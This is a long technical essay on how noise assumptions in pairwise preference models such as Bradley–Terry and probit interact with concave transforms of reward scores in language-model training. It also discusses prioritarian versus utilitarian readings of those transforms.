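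Argenziano and Gilboa object that this axiom lets society take from people as long as they don't notice. In a 2024 reply, Ng points out that the same two-person transfers are acceptable under their own sum. He also notes that Consistency assumes people care only about their own goods. This matters for language models because developers who train one model for everybody can't change one person's response without changing the others'. Ng's amended version of Consistency fits this case better because it holds other people's utility fixed instead of their goods, so it applies to two responses that are equally good for everyone but one person.

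The case for equal weights per noticeable difference is weakest where discernment comes from privilege. Argenziano and Gilboa imagine a connoisseur and a layperson who have to share a fine wine and an ordinary one. The connoisseur notices many differences between the wines, so counting them favors giving the connoisseur the fine one. They reply that the layperson could learn to appreciate good wine by drinking it, so a calculation over several periods might give the layperson some of it now. An editor who notices every clumsy sentence would have a similar advantage over someone who needs a chatbot's answer to fill in a benefits form, but teaching the applicant to notice clumsy sentences wouldn't meet that need.

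An annotator's noise depends on more than discernment. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) uses a Bradley–Terry model in which the noise reflects the annotator's commitment, which ranges from random labelling to full attention. On that view, a company could increase one group's weight in the sum by paying them better, without changing what any answer is worth to them. Similarly, a person who reads in a second language could be given less weight, even if clear answers matter more to that person than to anyone else.

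An annotator might also increase their own weight deliberately. In an earlier draft, *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* (2016), Argenziano and Gilboa argue that people can pretend to be less sensitive than they are but not more, so nobody can inflate their own weight. This is plausible for a test with right answers, such as which cup is sweeter. But preference labels have no right answers, and an annotator who always picks the shorter response will look perfectly consistent.

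Exaggerating is even easier when people state probabilities. Park and colleagues give an example in which one labeler assigns the first of two answers a probability of 60% and all the others assign it 20%. The most egalitarian version of their pooling rule takes the lowest probability that anyone assigns to each answer and rescales the results, which gives the first answer 33%. If the lone labeler claims 87% instead of 60%, the pooled figure rises to 60%. They propose charging labelers for the effect of their reports on everyone else, which they suggest a company could do by adjusting labelers' pay.

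## Does the assumed noise change what the transform recommends?

A change in the amount of noise rescales all of a person's score differences by the same factor, but a change in its assumed shape stretches some differences more than others. Suppose annotators have compared several responses with one reference response, often enough for us to know the win rates. Logistic and normal noise then imply these scores, with the reference at zero and the probit scores in standard deviations of the noise difference:

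| Win rate against the reference | Bradley–Terry score | Probit score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.25 | 1.60 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.67 | 1.63 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.28 | 1.71 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.33 | 1.98 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 3.09 | 2.24 |

If the ratio of logit to probit scores were constant, the two scales would differ only in their unit. Multiplying the probit score by 1.6 makes the scales agree near a 50% win rate, but at 99.9% it gives only 4.94, compared with a logit score of 6.91. The step from 99% to 99.9% is 2.1 times as large as the step from 75% to 90% under the logistic link, but only 1.26 times as large under the normal link.

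The difference comes from the tails of the two distributions. The chance that noise overturns a lead of x falls roughly as exp(−x) if the noise difference is logistic, and roughly as exp(−x²/2) if it is normal. Very high win rates therefore need much larger leads under logistic noise. The probit score is a concave function of the Bradley–Terry score above the reference and a convex function below it, so switching links changes the scores nonlinearly even before a developer applies any concave transform.

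Both sets of scores reproduce the win rates against the reference exactly, so only comparisons among the other responses can tell the links apart.

### Telling the links apart

Suppose X beats Y in 70% of comparisons and Y beats Z in 70%. Under the logistic link, the odds multiply, so X beats Z with odds of (7/3)², or 84.5% of the time. Under the normal link, the normal deviates add to 1.049, which gives 85.3%. We would need more than 15,000 labels on the pair X and Z to detect this gap with 80% power at the 5% significance level, even if we knew both 70% figures exactly.

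Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, describes a table that Luce published in 1959, in which Luce's and Thurstone's models gave virtually identical predictions for pairs. According to Andrich, in *Relationships Between the Thurstone and Rasch Approaches to Item Scaling*, rescaling the scores by a single constant brings the two models' predicted win rates within one percentage point of each other everywhere. The scores can still differ substantially when win rates are near 0% or 100%, because a fraction of a percentage point there can correspond to a large difference in score.

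Lopsided pairs make it easier to tell the two links apart. If X beats Y 90% of the time and Y beats Z 90% of the time, the logistic link predicts that X beats Z 98.8% of the time, and the normal link predicts 99.5%. About 1,500 labels would be enough to distinguish these predictions. But careless mistakes also matter most for such pairs. If annotators press the wrong button in 1% of comparisons, a true rate of 99.5% shows up as 98.5%, which is closer to the logistic prediction.

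The Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models belong to one family. Stern (1990), in *A Continuum of Paired Comparisons Models*, models a contest in which competitors score points at random, each at their own rate, and the first to reach k points wins. The time a competitor needs to score k points follows a gamma distribution with shape k. With k = 1, a competitor's chance of winning is their share of the two scoring rates, which is the Bradley–Terry model with scoring rates as worths. As k grows without limit, the model approaches Thurstone's. With k = 2, if A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, A beats C 84.9% of the time, which is between the logistic and normal predictions.

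Statisticians have asked whether such models differ in practice, as in *Are all linear paired comparison models empirically equivalent?* (1992). The calculations above suggest that nobody could tell the logistic and normal links apart with a few hundred labels per pair and win rates between about 10% and 90%.

Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, developed a formal test of whether comparisons fit a given link. They estimate the scores from half of the labels on each pair. From the other half, they estimate the squared gap between the pair's true win rate p and the model's prediction F. If one response wins W of the n remaining comparisons, the estimate is

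W(W − 1)/(n(n − 1)) − 2F·W/n + F².

Over repeated samples, the first term averages p² and W/n averages p, so the expression averages (p − F)². Chance variation in the labels therefore doesn't count as misfit. Makur and Singh add up the estimates for all pairs and reject the link if the total exceeds the 95th percentile of totals from data simulated from that link.

Makur and Singh applied the test to votes from a public chatbot leaderboard. For small groups of frequently compared chatbots, it rejected the logistic and normal links on only about 10% of random splits of the data. With 21 chatbots, it rejected both on about 60%, so the result doesn't favour either link. The rejections may come from a bias towards the response shown first rather than from the shape of the link. Makur and Singh kept track of which response voters saw first, and a model based only on score differences can't represent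 that bias.

### What pairs leave open about each response's noise

Several kinds of noise in the individual responses can produce the same link, because the link describes the difference between two noise terms. If we flip Gumbel noise so that its long tail is on the left, the differences are still logistic. Yellott found other distributions that also give logistic differences, although he thought them unappealing as models of judgment. The normal model is the one important exception, since no other independent noise with a common distribution reproduces all its predictions for pairs.

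Yellott (1980), in *Generalized Thurstone Models for Ranking*, compares inferring the noise in a single response from pairwise choices to X-ray diffraction. Crystallographers can measure the strength of each wave component of a pattern, but they lose the phases, which describe how the components line up. Pairwise choices likewise give the strengths of the noise's components but not their phases.

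None of this affects pairwise scores or a transform of them, because the calculation uses only the link. The noise distribution does matter when people choose among three or more responses. Suppose someone sees all three wine-stain answers at once. With Gumbel noise, they pick A as the best 75% of the time, which is A's share of the total worth. With flipped Gumbel noise, they pick A 78% of the time, although the percentages for all three pairs are the same. Yellott proved that only Gumbel noise gives the Bradley–Terry shares for both pairs and triples, so choices from triples can show here whether the noise is Gumbel.

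He also offered a reason to prefer Gumbel noise. Suppose a person may take one drink from a tray that holds a coffee, a tea and a milk. The chance that they take coffee should stay the same if the tray instead holds five identical cups of each drink. Among models with independent noise of the same shape for every option, only Gumbel noise guarantees this. The principle is appealing for choices among many options, but annotators who compare two responses at a time never choose from a larger set with duplicates, so it gives little reason to expect the logistic link to be accurate for their choices.

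### When the ranking flips

Suppose two people compare two new responses, A and B, with a reference response. Person 1 prefers A to the reference 2% of the time, and person 2 prefers A to the reference 50% of the time. Each prefers B to the reference 4% of the time. A developer gives the reference a score of zero for both people and chooses the new response with the lower sum of exp(−score) over the two people, which is the exponential rule with α = 1.

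Under the logistic link, exp(−score) equals the odds against the response, (1 − p)/p. A's total is 49 + 1 = 50 and B's is 24 + 24 = 48, so B is better because its total is lower. For the normal link, we multiply the probit scores by 1.6 so that one point means the same as a Bradley–Terry point when win rates are near 50%. Person 1's score for A is then −3.29, and both people's score for B is −2.80. The totals are 27.7 for A and 32.9 for B, so A is better. Both links fit all four win rates perfectly.

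Going from a 4% win rate to a 2% win rate multiplies the loss by 2.04 under the logistic link but only by 1.62 under the normal link. The difference is larger at lower win rates, where going from 0.2% to 0.1% still doubles the logistic loss but multiplies the normal loss by only 1.40. The same α therefore implies less aversion to bad outcomes under the normal link. In this example, α would have to exceed about 1.41 for the normal link to favour B, so a developer who reports α also needs to report the link.

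Thurstone himself suggested trying other distributions in place of the normal. The next table adds four links, all scaled to the same slope at 50%. The linear link is a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. The Laplace link follows from exponential noise, and Yellott shows that it makes the same predictions for pairs as a threshold model that Richard Dawkins proposed in 1969. The Cauchy link,

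F(t) = ½ + arctan(t)/π before scaling,

has very heavy tails, which means that large disturbances are common.

| Link | Two steps of 70% lead to | Total loss for A | Total loss for B | Better response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 90.0% | 7.8 | 12.6 | A |
| Normal | 85.3% | 27.7 | 32.9 | A |
| Stern's model with k = 2 | 84.9% | 37.0 | 39.5 | A |
| Logistic | 84.5% | 50 | 48 | B |
| Laplace | 82.0% | 626 | 312.5 | B |
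| Cauchy | 80.8% | about 600 million | about 48,000 | B |

If the assumed noise has heavier tails, a response that wins only 2% of the time gets a score further down the scale. Under the Cauchy link, person 1's score for A is −20.2, and person 2's scores have almost no effect on what the rule recommends. In Stern's family, the ranking already flips between k = 1 and k = 2, even though the two models' predictions for the 70% chain differ by only 0.4 percentage points.

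Switching between the logistic and normal links should rarely change the recommendation when win rates are moderate. With A's current win rates, the two links disagree whenever B's win rate with both people is between 3.8% and 5.0%. If person 1 preferred A to the reference 10% of the time instead of 2%, the links would disagree only when B's win rate was between 16.7% and 17.8%. Heavy tails matter more, since in that milder case the logistic and Cauchy links disagree whenever B's win rate is between 11.9% and 16.7%.

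More labels could help settle the original example. If person 1 compared A with B directly, they would choose A 33% of the time under the logistic link and 38% under the normal link. Telling these rates apart reliably would take about 650 labels from that one person, even if the other win rates were known exactly.

### Objectives that use win rates

The log-sigmoid function of Wang and colleagues behaves differently, because they derived it as the log of a response's chance of beating the reference. For a general link, the corresponding function is

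log F(r − r_ref).

Under any correct link F, F(r − r_ref) is the true win rate p, so the transformed score is log p. In the two-person example, A's logs add up to log(0.02 × 0.5), or −4.6, and B's to log(0.04 × 0.04), or −6.4. A is therefore better in every row of the table, and the developer can compare A and B from the win rates without computing reward scores.

This only works for measured win rates. Suppose response M loses to the reference 90% of the time and response N loses to M 90% of the time, but nobody has compared N with the reference. The logistic link predicts that N beats the reference 1.2% of the time, and the normal link predicts 0.5%. The logs of these win rates are −4.4 and −5.3, so with a KL coefficient of 1, training on the logistic prediction gives N 2.4 times as much weight, before normalization, as training on the normal one. If M instead beats the reference 90% of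 the time and N beats M 90% of the time, the predictions are 98.8% and 99.5%, and their logs differ by only 0.007. The choice of link therefore mainly affects how much weight training gives to poor responses.

Most of a reward model's win rates are extrapolated in this way. Developers can check them by having annotators compare a sample of responses directly with their references, including some that the reward model scores very low.

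A developer who wants to minimize the odds against each response can also apply the exponential rule without a link function, by writing the loss as (1 − p)/p. This loss favours B in the example whatever noise is assumed, but it measures how often people prefer the reference, not how much worse the response is for them.

### Estimating the link from the data

Developers can estimate a link instead of choosing one. Kallus proposes three methods that either estimate the link or avoid the need to. In each, as in DPO, a response's score comes from how much more likely the trained language model is to give it than the original model is.

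One method holds the scores fixed and finds the increasing step function that best predicts the labels from the score differences. It then holds that function fixed, adjusts the scores, and repeats. With enough data this finds the right language model, but the function's steps make training difficult.

Another method predicts the result of a comparison with a smooth curve, which it estimates by averaging the labels of other comparisons with similar score differences, giving the most similar ones the most weight. Kallus proves that small errors in this curve have only a second-order effect on the trained model. The method can give better responses lower scores, because reversing every score and flipping the curve gives the same predictions. Developers therefore have to check afterwards that responses with higher scores win more often.

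His third method compares pairs with other pairs, so it needs no curve. Let sᵢ be the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one in comparison i. DPO minimizes the sum of log(1 + exp(−sᵢ)). The pairs-of-pairs method instead minimizes the sum of

log(1 + exp(−(sᵢ + sⱼ)))

over all pairs of comparisons i and j. The idea is that a difference that led to a win should be larger than a difference that led to a loss, which holds for any increasing link that treats the two responses symmetrically. In its exact form, the method counts how often this is true. The logistic function in the formula is a smooth substitute for counting, and it brings back some dependence on the shape of the noise.

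Kallus tested the methods with simulated annotators whose link was the average of two logistic curves, one shifted left and the other right by the same amount. A shift of zero gives an ordinary logistic link. With the largest shift, 1.5, a response with a true lead of 1 wins only 56% of comparisons, but one with a lead of 2 wins 94%. Someone who assumed a single logistic curve would conclude that the second lead was more than 11 times as large as the first.

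In the first experiment, each run used 1,000 comparisons and a small neural network that chose among ten actions. Averaged over 1,000 runs, the reward from DPO fell as the shift grew. The smooth-curve method did best at every shift. The step-function method did worse than the others at small shifts but lost little reward as the shift grew. The pairs-of-pairs method lost little reward at small shifts but more at large ones. In the second experiment, Kallus trained the 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, a language model, on simulated preferences for 5,000 prompts, and a separate reward model supplied the true rewards. DPO again did worse as the shift grew. The pairs-of-pairs method was the most stable of the three alternatives, although the results come from only four runs.

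These experiments show that assuming a logistic link can do damage when the annotators' true link is very different, but not that real annotators' links are that different. The simulated annotators were much further from logistic than normally distributed noise would make them.

Even with a good estimate of the link, a developer wouldn't know which α to use, because the unit of the scores is still arbitrary. Kallus can ignore the unit because he fixes how far the new language model may drift from the original one. The exponential rule depends on the unit, since doubling every score has the same effect as doubling α. A developer could set the unit by convention, for instance by defining one point as the lead that wins 73% of comparisons, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

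An estimated curve is least reliable in the tails, where comparisons are scarce. In the Qwen3 experiment, the smooth-curve method kept every predicted win rate between 0.01% and 99.99% and mixed 5% of a logistic curve into the estimate to help training. These adjustments hardly matter for typical responses, but for a response that almost always loses, they could change the score a lot and exp(−score) even more.

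### Learning from signs alone

We could assume even less, only that the better response wins more than half the time. How often it wins could then vary from pair to pair in any way above one half. Charles Manski studied models of this kind in econometrics in the 1970s. Kallus explains that choices then reveal only the sign of each score difference, so any two sets of scores that rank each pair the same way fit the choices equally well. A score r and a concave transform g(r) always rank pairs the same way, so choices can't distinguish them.

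The exception is a score that is a weighted sum of measured features. The signs can then determine the weights up to a common factor, but the basic estimator's error shrinks only with the cube root of the number of labels, so halving the error takes eight times as many labels. Estimators that rely on a single shared link need only four times as many.

Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Sign-SZPO*, train a policy (a program that chooses actions) using only the sign of each comparison, meaning which side won. They change the policy's parameters slightly in a random direction and have a judge compare the behaviour of the old and new versions. If the new version wins a majority of votes, they move the parameters in that direction, and if it loses, they move them the opposite way. They prove that for any smooth increasing link, the policy approaches a point where small changes no longer help, up to an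 error that depends on how well the judge can tell similar policies apart.

They tested the method on two simulated robots, with a judge whose link was either logistic or linear. One of the rival methods, ZPG, works in a similar way but assumes a logistic link to estimate the size of each improvement. These are the average rewards of the final policies:

| Robot and true link | ZPG, which assumes logistic | Signs only |
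|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, logistic | 1,734 | 1,589 |
| HalfCheetah, linear | 1,346 | 1,542 |
| Hopper, logistic | 3,079 | 3,055 |
| Hopper, linear | 2,831 | 3,006 |

ZPG did slightly better when its assumption was correct and worse when it was wrong. Even with a wrong assumption, it learned useful behaviour, because its estimate of each improvement was wrong only in size, not in direction.

A developer can't simply add a concave transform to this method. In the theory, the judge compares batches of behaviour by their average reward, so the rewards are averaged before the developer sees a label. To maximize the average of g(r) instead, the developer would need judges who give extra weight to the worst results in a batch. For a chatbot, the developer could show annotators ten answers from each of two language models and ask which set is better overall. If one terrible answer puts annotators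 off more than several good ones please them, their choices will reflect that aversion, and the developer won't have to specify g or a link function.

### Checking a ranking under several links

Developers who want to transform scores can test how much their results depend on the link by refitting the reward model under several links, such as the normal, logistic and Cauchy, with −log F(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)) as the training loss. Converting the old scores with a formula isn't enough, because the link also affects how strongly surprising labels influence the fit. If an annotator rejects a response that leads by 8 points, the loss for that label is 8.0 under the logistic link and 15.1 under the normal link with the same slope at 50%. A few mistaken labels can therefore pull a normal-link fit much further than a logistic one.

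The next step is to compare how well the versions predict held-out labels. The difference between the logistic and normal links will usually be tiny. For the pair X and Z at the end of the 70% chain, using the wrong link raises the average loss by about 0.00025, from a base of 0.43. Random variation between training runs could easily hide that. The comparison is more useful for ruling out extreme links, and it works best on prompts with at least three responses and some lopsided win rates.

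Developers can then estimate the link with one of Kallus's methods, or test the candidates with Makur and Singh's procedure if some pairs have repeated labels. Sometimes no link will fit. Shapira and colleagues construct an example with four responses, two of which agree with a user's mistaken belief. The average log odds favour agreement when taken over all pairs of an agreeing and a non-agreeing response, weighted by how often the original language model gives each response. Yet the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are lower on average for the agreeing responses. One pair, in which the agreeing response wins 98% of the time, dominates the average log odds but has much less influence on the fitted scores.

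In the same example, response c beats b 64% of the time, b beats d 98% of the time and d beats c 94% of the time. Another link wouldn't solve the problem, because no scores can put c above b, b above d and d above c. Developers who find strong cycles like this should question the scores before they consider any transform of them.

For the links that remain, developers can set a common unit, apply the transform with a range of values for α, and report which rankings hold in every case. They should also report the win rates against the reference, so readers can see whether a result depends on rates near zero. In the two-person example, the choice between A and B would count as unresolved until person 1 had compared them several hundred times. If both people preferred B to the reference 20% of the time instead of 4%, B would be better under all six links with α = 1, and the developer could report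 that ranking without knowing the shape of the noise.

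## Is the transform priority for the worse off or a new measure of well-being?

Suppose a developer has settled on a link, a zero and a unit, and picks the response with the highest Σ g(r_i). Two different beliefs could lead them to the same response. They may believe that a gain matters more when it goes to someone who is badly served. Or they may believe that raw scores exaggerate gains at the top, and that g corrects this, so that they are adding up how much each person benefits.

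Philosophers have found the same ambiguity in prioritarianism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) defines prioritarianism as ranking outcomes by Σ g(w_i), where w_i is person i's lifetime well-being and g is increasing and strictly concave. Utilitarianism ranks outcomes by Σ w_i.

### The collapse objection

Derek Parfit made prioritarianism prominent in a 1991 lecture that began with a case from Thomas Nagel. A parent of two can move to the city, where the seriously ill child will get treatment, or to a suburb, where the healthy child will flourish. Parfit assigned numbers to the children's well-being, which we call w. The table also gives a second measure, w* = 20 − 100/w.

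| | Healthy child, w | Ill child, w | Total w | Healthy child, w* | Ill child, w* | Total w* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 20 | 10 | 30 | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Suburb | 25 | 9 | 34 | 16 | 8.9 | 24.9 |

A utilitarian who measures well-being by w chooses the suburb, because the healthy child gains five times as much from it as the ill child loses. A prioritarian who accepts w, but uses this concave function to give priority to the ill child, chooses the city. A utilitarian who thinks w* is the right measure of well-being also chooses the city, because in w* the healthy child gains 1 from the suburb and the ill child loses 1.1.

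Anyone can do this with any g by defining w* as g(w). The Encyclopedia attributes the objection to John Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991), and in *Equality versus Priority* (2015) Broome again doubted that prioritarianism is intelligible. In *Lessons from economics*, Broome asks what makes one quantity of well-being greater than another. A plausible answer is that the greater quantity counts for more when we weigh the two. On that account, if a benefit to the ill child counts for more, it is a greater benefit, and priority adds nothing.

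### Scores, worths and the Atkinson family

For reward scores, nobody has to invent a second measure, because the Bradley–Terry model already supplies one. A score is the logarithm of a worth, so

Σ r_i = Σ log v_i = log(v_1 · v_2 · … · v_n).

Adding up people's scores therefore ranks responses by the product of their worths. For a given total worth, the product is largest when everyone has the same worth, so a utilitarian who adds up scores is averse to inequality in worths.

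Economists often express such aversion with a family of functions named after Anthony Atkinson. Nebel (2021), in *Utils and Shmutils*, gives the definition, written here with ε for the degree of priority:

g(w) = w^(1−ε) / (1 − ε), or g(w) = log w when ε = 1.

The parameter ε must be positive, and a larger ε gives more priority to the worse off. At ε = 0 the formula would return w itself, which is utilitarianism. If we put worth in place of w and set ε = 1 + α, we get

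v^(−α) / (−α) = −exp(−αr) / α.

Dividing by the positive number α doesn't change the ranking, so this is the exponential rule, −Σ exp(−αr_i). It is also an Atkinson function of worth with parameter 1 + α.

We can check this with two people and three responses, using a reference response with a worth of 1 for both people:

| Response | Worths | Scores | Total worth (ε = 0) | Total score (ε = 1) | Total of 1/v, or exp(−r) (ε = 2) |
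|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 and 1 | 2.77 and 0 | 17 | 2.77 | 1.06 |
| B | 12 and 2 | 2.48 and 0.69 | 14 | 3.18 | 0.58 |
| C | 5 and 4 | 1.61 and 1.39 | 9 | 3.00 | 0.45 |

Lower totals are better in the last column. A has the highest total worth, B has the highest total score, and C ranks first under the exponential rule with α = 1.

A developer who chooses C might be giving priority to the person who is worse off, whether worths or scores measure well-being. But if −exp(−r) measures well-being, the developer is a utilitarian. A developer who adds raw scores and chooses B is a utilitarian if scores measure well-being and a prioritarian if worths do.

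The labels are equally consistent with these readings, because worths and scores predict the same choices. The labels also don't determine the degree of priority. If well-being is some power of worth, as the earlier argument about proportional noise allows, the rule that chooses C has an ε of 2 when well-being equals worth, 1.5 when it is worth squared, and 3 when it is the square root of worth.

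This matters for a disagreement among prioritarians about which g to use. According to Nebel, Matthew Adler, a leading defender of the view, favours the Atkinson family because multiplying everyone's well-being by the same number never changes its rankings, and rejects the Kolm–Pollak family, −exp(−λw), because such multiplication can change its rankings. The exponential rule is an Atkinson function of worth and a Kolm–Pollak function of score, so we can't use Adler's condition to decide whether to accept it until we know whether worth or score measures well-being.

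Nebel thinks the condition is a mistake. He treats λ as a quantity with a unit, such as "1 per unit of well-being", rather than a pure number. If we measure well-being in another unit, the number we write for λ changes but λ stays the same. Similarly, if a tree doubles in height every year, its height after time t is proportional to 2^(t/1 year), but this doesn't make the year the only correct unit of time. The α of the exponential rule is likewise "1 per point of score". This removes the conflict over units, but one point of score is one unit of annotators' noise, so the developer has still tied the degree of priority to how inconsistently people choose.

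Atkinson functions are also either undefined for negative well-being or give the wrong kind of priority there. Nebel considers this a decisive problem, because some lives may be worse than not living. Worths avoid the problem because they are always positive, but this also makes worth a strange measure of well-being. If the reference has a worth of 1, even the most harmful answer lowers a person's worth by less than 1, while response A raises person 1's by 15. Lethal medical advice would then count as a smaller loss than the gain from doubling the odds of beating the reference.

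### The reply: well-being has its own measure

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Adler answers the collapse objection by arguing that w and w* imply different claims about people, because they differ on how the healthy child's gain compares with the ill child's loss. We should settle that comparison with an account of well-being that is plausible in its own right, and only then choose a moral ranking. Defining w* as g(w) adjusts the measure to fit the ranking. If an independent measure shows that the healthy child's gain is five times the ill child's loss, a parent who still moves to the city is giving priority to the ill child.

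The reply shows that prioritarianism can be a distinct view, but prioritarians still have to say how to measure benefits. In *Prioritarianism and the Measure of Utility*, Otsuka objects that Parfit merely stipulates the sizes of benefits, and argues that nobody can assess the view without knowing what makes one benefit larger than another.

One candidate is the utility that economists derive from choices under risk, named after John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. By definition, a person prefers whichever gamble has the highest expected utility. A theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955 makes this measure awkward for prioritarians. In Broome's version it has three premises:

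- What is better for each person, among risky prospects, satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
- What is better overall satisfies them too.
- If a prospect is better for someone and at least as good for everyone, it is better overall, and if two prospects are equally good for everyone, they are equally good overall.

A sum of people's utilities, Σ u_i, can therefore represent what is better overall. This sum is utilitarian if utility measures well-being, and prioritarian if utility is a strictly concave function of well-being. In the prioritarian case, inequality is bad to exactly the degree that risk is bad for a single person. Broome finds this match surprising because fairness matters between people but has no bearing on one person's gamble.

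Harsanyi took utility to be well-being. Broome attributes this to confusion over the word "utility". Kenneth Arrow had already pointed out in 1951 that we could square the utility scale and describe the same behaviour as maximizing the expected square root of the new numbers. Amartya Sen later objected that expected utility theory yields only an ordinal scale, whereas utilitarian sums need a cardinal one. Weymark's *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005) examines attempts to answer Sen with formal measurement theory.

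Broome nonetheless thinks the theorem strengthens the case for utility as the measure, because the same numbers would then apply both to one person's gambles and to trade-offs between people. Prioritarians can resist by rejecting a premise or by measuring well-being differently. In *Antiprioritarianism*, Greaves (2015) distinguishes prioritarians who take quantity of well-being as primitive from those who apply the concave function to von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. She argues that the intuition behind prioritarianism, that the worse off should have priority, does not support the version built on utility.

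### Could reward scores be the measure?

Reward scores meet one of Adler's demands because developers fit them to labels before anyone chooses g, so the scores aren't tailored to a moral ranking. They must also be a plausible measure of well-being, and the earlier evidence gives only limited support for that. Score differences tracked time trade-offs well for carefully matched descriptions of ill health, but there is no comparable evidence for written answers. People's choices also don't determine the zero or unit of their personal scores.

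Even a perfect measure of how much people like an answer would not show how well off they are. Prioritarians usually apply g to a whole life, and a single answer changes most lives very little. Let W_i be person i's lifetime well-being under the reference response, and suppose that another response adds a small amount k·r_i to it. Then

g(W_i + k·r_i) ≈ g(W_i) + g′(W_i)·k·r_i,

where g′(W_i) is the slope of g at W_i. The first term is the same for every response. A prioritarian should therefore rank responses by approximately

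Σ g′(W_i)·r_i,

a weighted sum of untransformed scores. With g(w) = log w, someone whose life is at level 50 gets twice the weight of someone at level 100, whichever of them likes the response more. Pairwise labels contain no information about these weights.

Applying g to the scores themselves can give priority to the wrong person. Suppose a wealthy user finds the tone of an answer about debt irritating, and a user who is about to lose their home finds the answer fairly helpful. The wealthy user has the lower score, so the transform gives more weight to improving the answer for that user. The approximation fails for answers that change a large part of someone's life, such as advice about a dangerous dose, where a curve in the size of the benefit could matter.

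Some philosophers apply priority to shorter periods instead of whole lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* cite work on this by McKerlie, Holtug and others. On this view, someone who has a bad year would get priority even if the rest of their life went well. But someone can have a bad year and still get excellent answers from a chatbot, so scores aren't the right measure here either.

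### A test within one person's life

To tell whether g corrects a faulty measure of well-being or expresses priority for people who are worse off than others, we can look for the same curvature in trade-offs within one person's life. Only that person's interests are at stake in those trade-offs, so a correction should still apply, but priority should have no role.

In Otsuka's version of Nagel's case, the parent has only one child, who has a 50% chance of developing the disability and a 50% chance of staying healthy, and the parent must move before finding out which. With Parfit's numbers, the child's expected w is 17 in the suburb and 15 in the city, while the expected w* is 12.4 in the suburb and 12.5 in the city. A parent who would choose the suburb for this child, but the city when there are two children, accepts w and adds some concern for how benefits are distributed between people.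 A parent who would choose the city both times may simply measure well-being by w*.

Developers could run a similar test on scores. Take an annotator for whom the wine-stain answers A, B and D have worths of 12, 3 and 1. Offer a choice between getting B for certain and a lottery that gives A with probability p and D otherwise, and vary p until the annotator is indifferent. If h is the function of score whose expected value the annotator maximizes, then

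p = (h(B) − h(D)) / (h(A) − h(D)),

where h(B) is short for the value of h at B's score. Suppose the developer uses the exponential rule with α = 1 between people. Whatever curvature remains after we allow for h is priority:

| Probability p at indifference | Matching h | What the exponential rule adds between people |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | exp(r), the worth | Priority, with an Atkinson parameter of 2 |
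| 44% | r, the score | Priority, in the Kolm–Pollak form |
| 59% | −exp(−r/2) | Weaker priority |
| 73% | −exp(−r) | Nothing |

One lottery can't establish the whole shape of h, since many functions pass through the same three points. Several lotteries with intermediate answers would narrow it down.

The annotator may also dislike risk itself. Broome asks why, if each hour spent on something good is equally good, one hour for certain should be no better than an even chance of two hours or none. A high p might reflect caution rather than smaller gains at the top. Developers could avoid this problem by asking about outcomes that involve no risk. For two similar prompts, they could ask whether the annotator would rather have one answer like A and one like D, or two like B. A and D together have the higher total worth (13 against 6) and the higher total score (2.48 against 2.20), but two answers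 like B have the higher total of −exp(−r) (−0.67 against −1.08). The test works only if the value of each answer doesn't depend on the other, as in the exchanges of household appliances that Suppes and Winet described.

### Where prioritarians reject the test

Parfit would give priority a role even within one life. On his view, priority depends on a person's absolute level, and he held that helping the disabled child would be just as urgent if the child had no sibling. In *Another defence of the priority view* (2012), he gave extra weight both to low outcomes and to poor prospects. Otsuka reports that, on this version, the parent of one child should still choose the city. Otsuka himself thinks the parent may choose the suburb, because the child would rationally prefer it out of self-interest and no other child has a competing claim.

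Prioritarians also disagree about when to apply g. Ex post prioritarianism transforms the well-being in each possible outcome and then takes the expected value. With g(w) = 20 − 100/w, it ranks the city above the suburb for the only child, by 12.5 to 12.4. Ex ante prioritarianism takes each person's expected well-being and then transforms it. It ranks the suburb above the city, by 14.1 to 13.3, which preserves the proposed separation between one-person and many-person cases.

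Wlodek Rabinowicz offers a way to keep the test without giving up priority in one-person cases. In *Prioritarianism for prospects*, he accepts utility as the measure of well-being but rejects the premise that a prospect is better overall whenever it is better for someone and worse for nobody. As Broome explains, Rabinowicz separates what is better for the person from what is better overall, so the suburb can be better for the only child even if the city is better overall. For reward scores, the lottery question should therefore be which option annotators want for themselves, because a developer's judgment about which option to give them might already include priority.

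The test is less fair to prioritarians who think that people's own attitudes to risk follow the same concave function g. An annotator with that attitude to risk would be indifferent at 73% in the example, so the test would classify the exponential rule as utilitarian. These prioritarians would reply that well-being has an independent measure and that risk to it is bad for the person. The lottery can't refute them, although the choice between certain pairs of answers might.

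A difference between one-person and many-person cases could also be due to autonomy. *Prioritarianism*, which defends a pluralist form of the view, argues that we should treat the cases differently because autonomy matters when we choose on behalf of one person. An annotator's wish to decide which risks to take with their own answers is therefore not evidence about the size of the benefits.

Developers have to choose whether to average scores or transform them first, because a language model that samples its answers gives every user a lottery over responses. Suppose response X scores 2 for person 1 and 0 for person 2, response Y scores 0 and 2, and response Z scores 0.9 for both. One language model gives X half the time and Y half the time, and another always gives Z. With g(r) = −exp(−r), if developers transform the scores before averaging, the model that always gives Z has the higher total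 across the two people, −0.81 against −1.14. If they average each person's scores first, the mixture of X and Y has the higher total, −0.74 against −0.81. Both people have a higher expected score under the mixture, 1 rather than 0.9, but Z has a higher transformed total than either X or Y.

Ordinary training on transformed scores applies g to each sampled response, so it follows the ex post order. Someone who asks many similar questions will get answers like X and answers like Y about equally often. Transforming each answer separately therefore penalizes unevenness within that person's experience as well as inequality between people.
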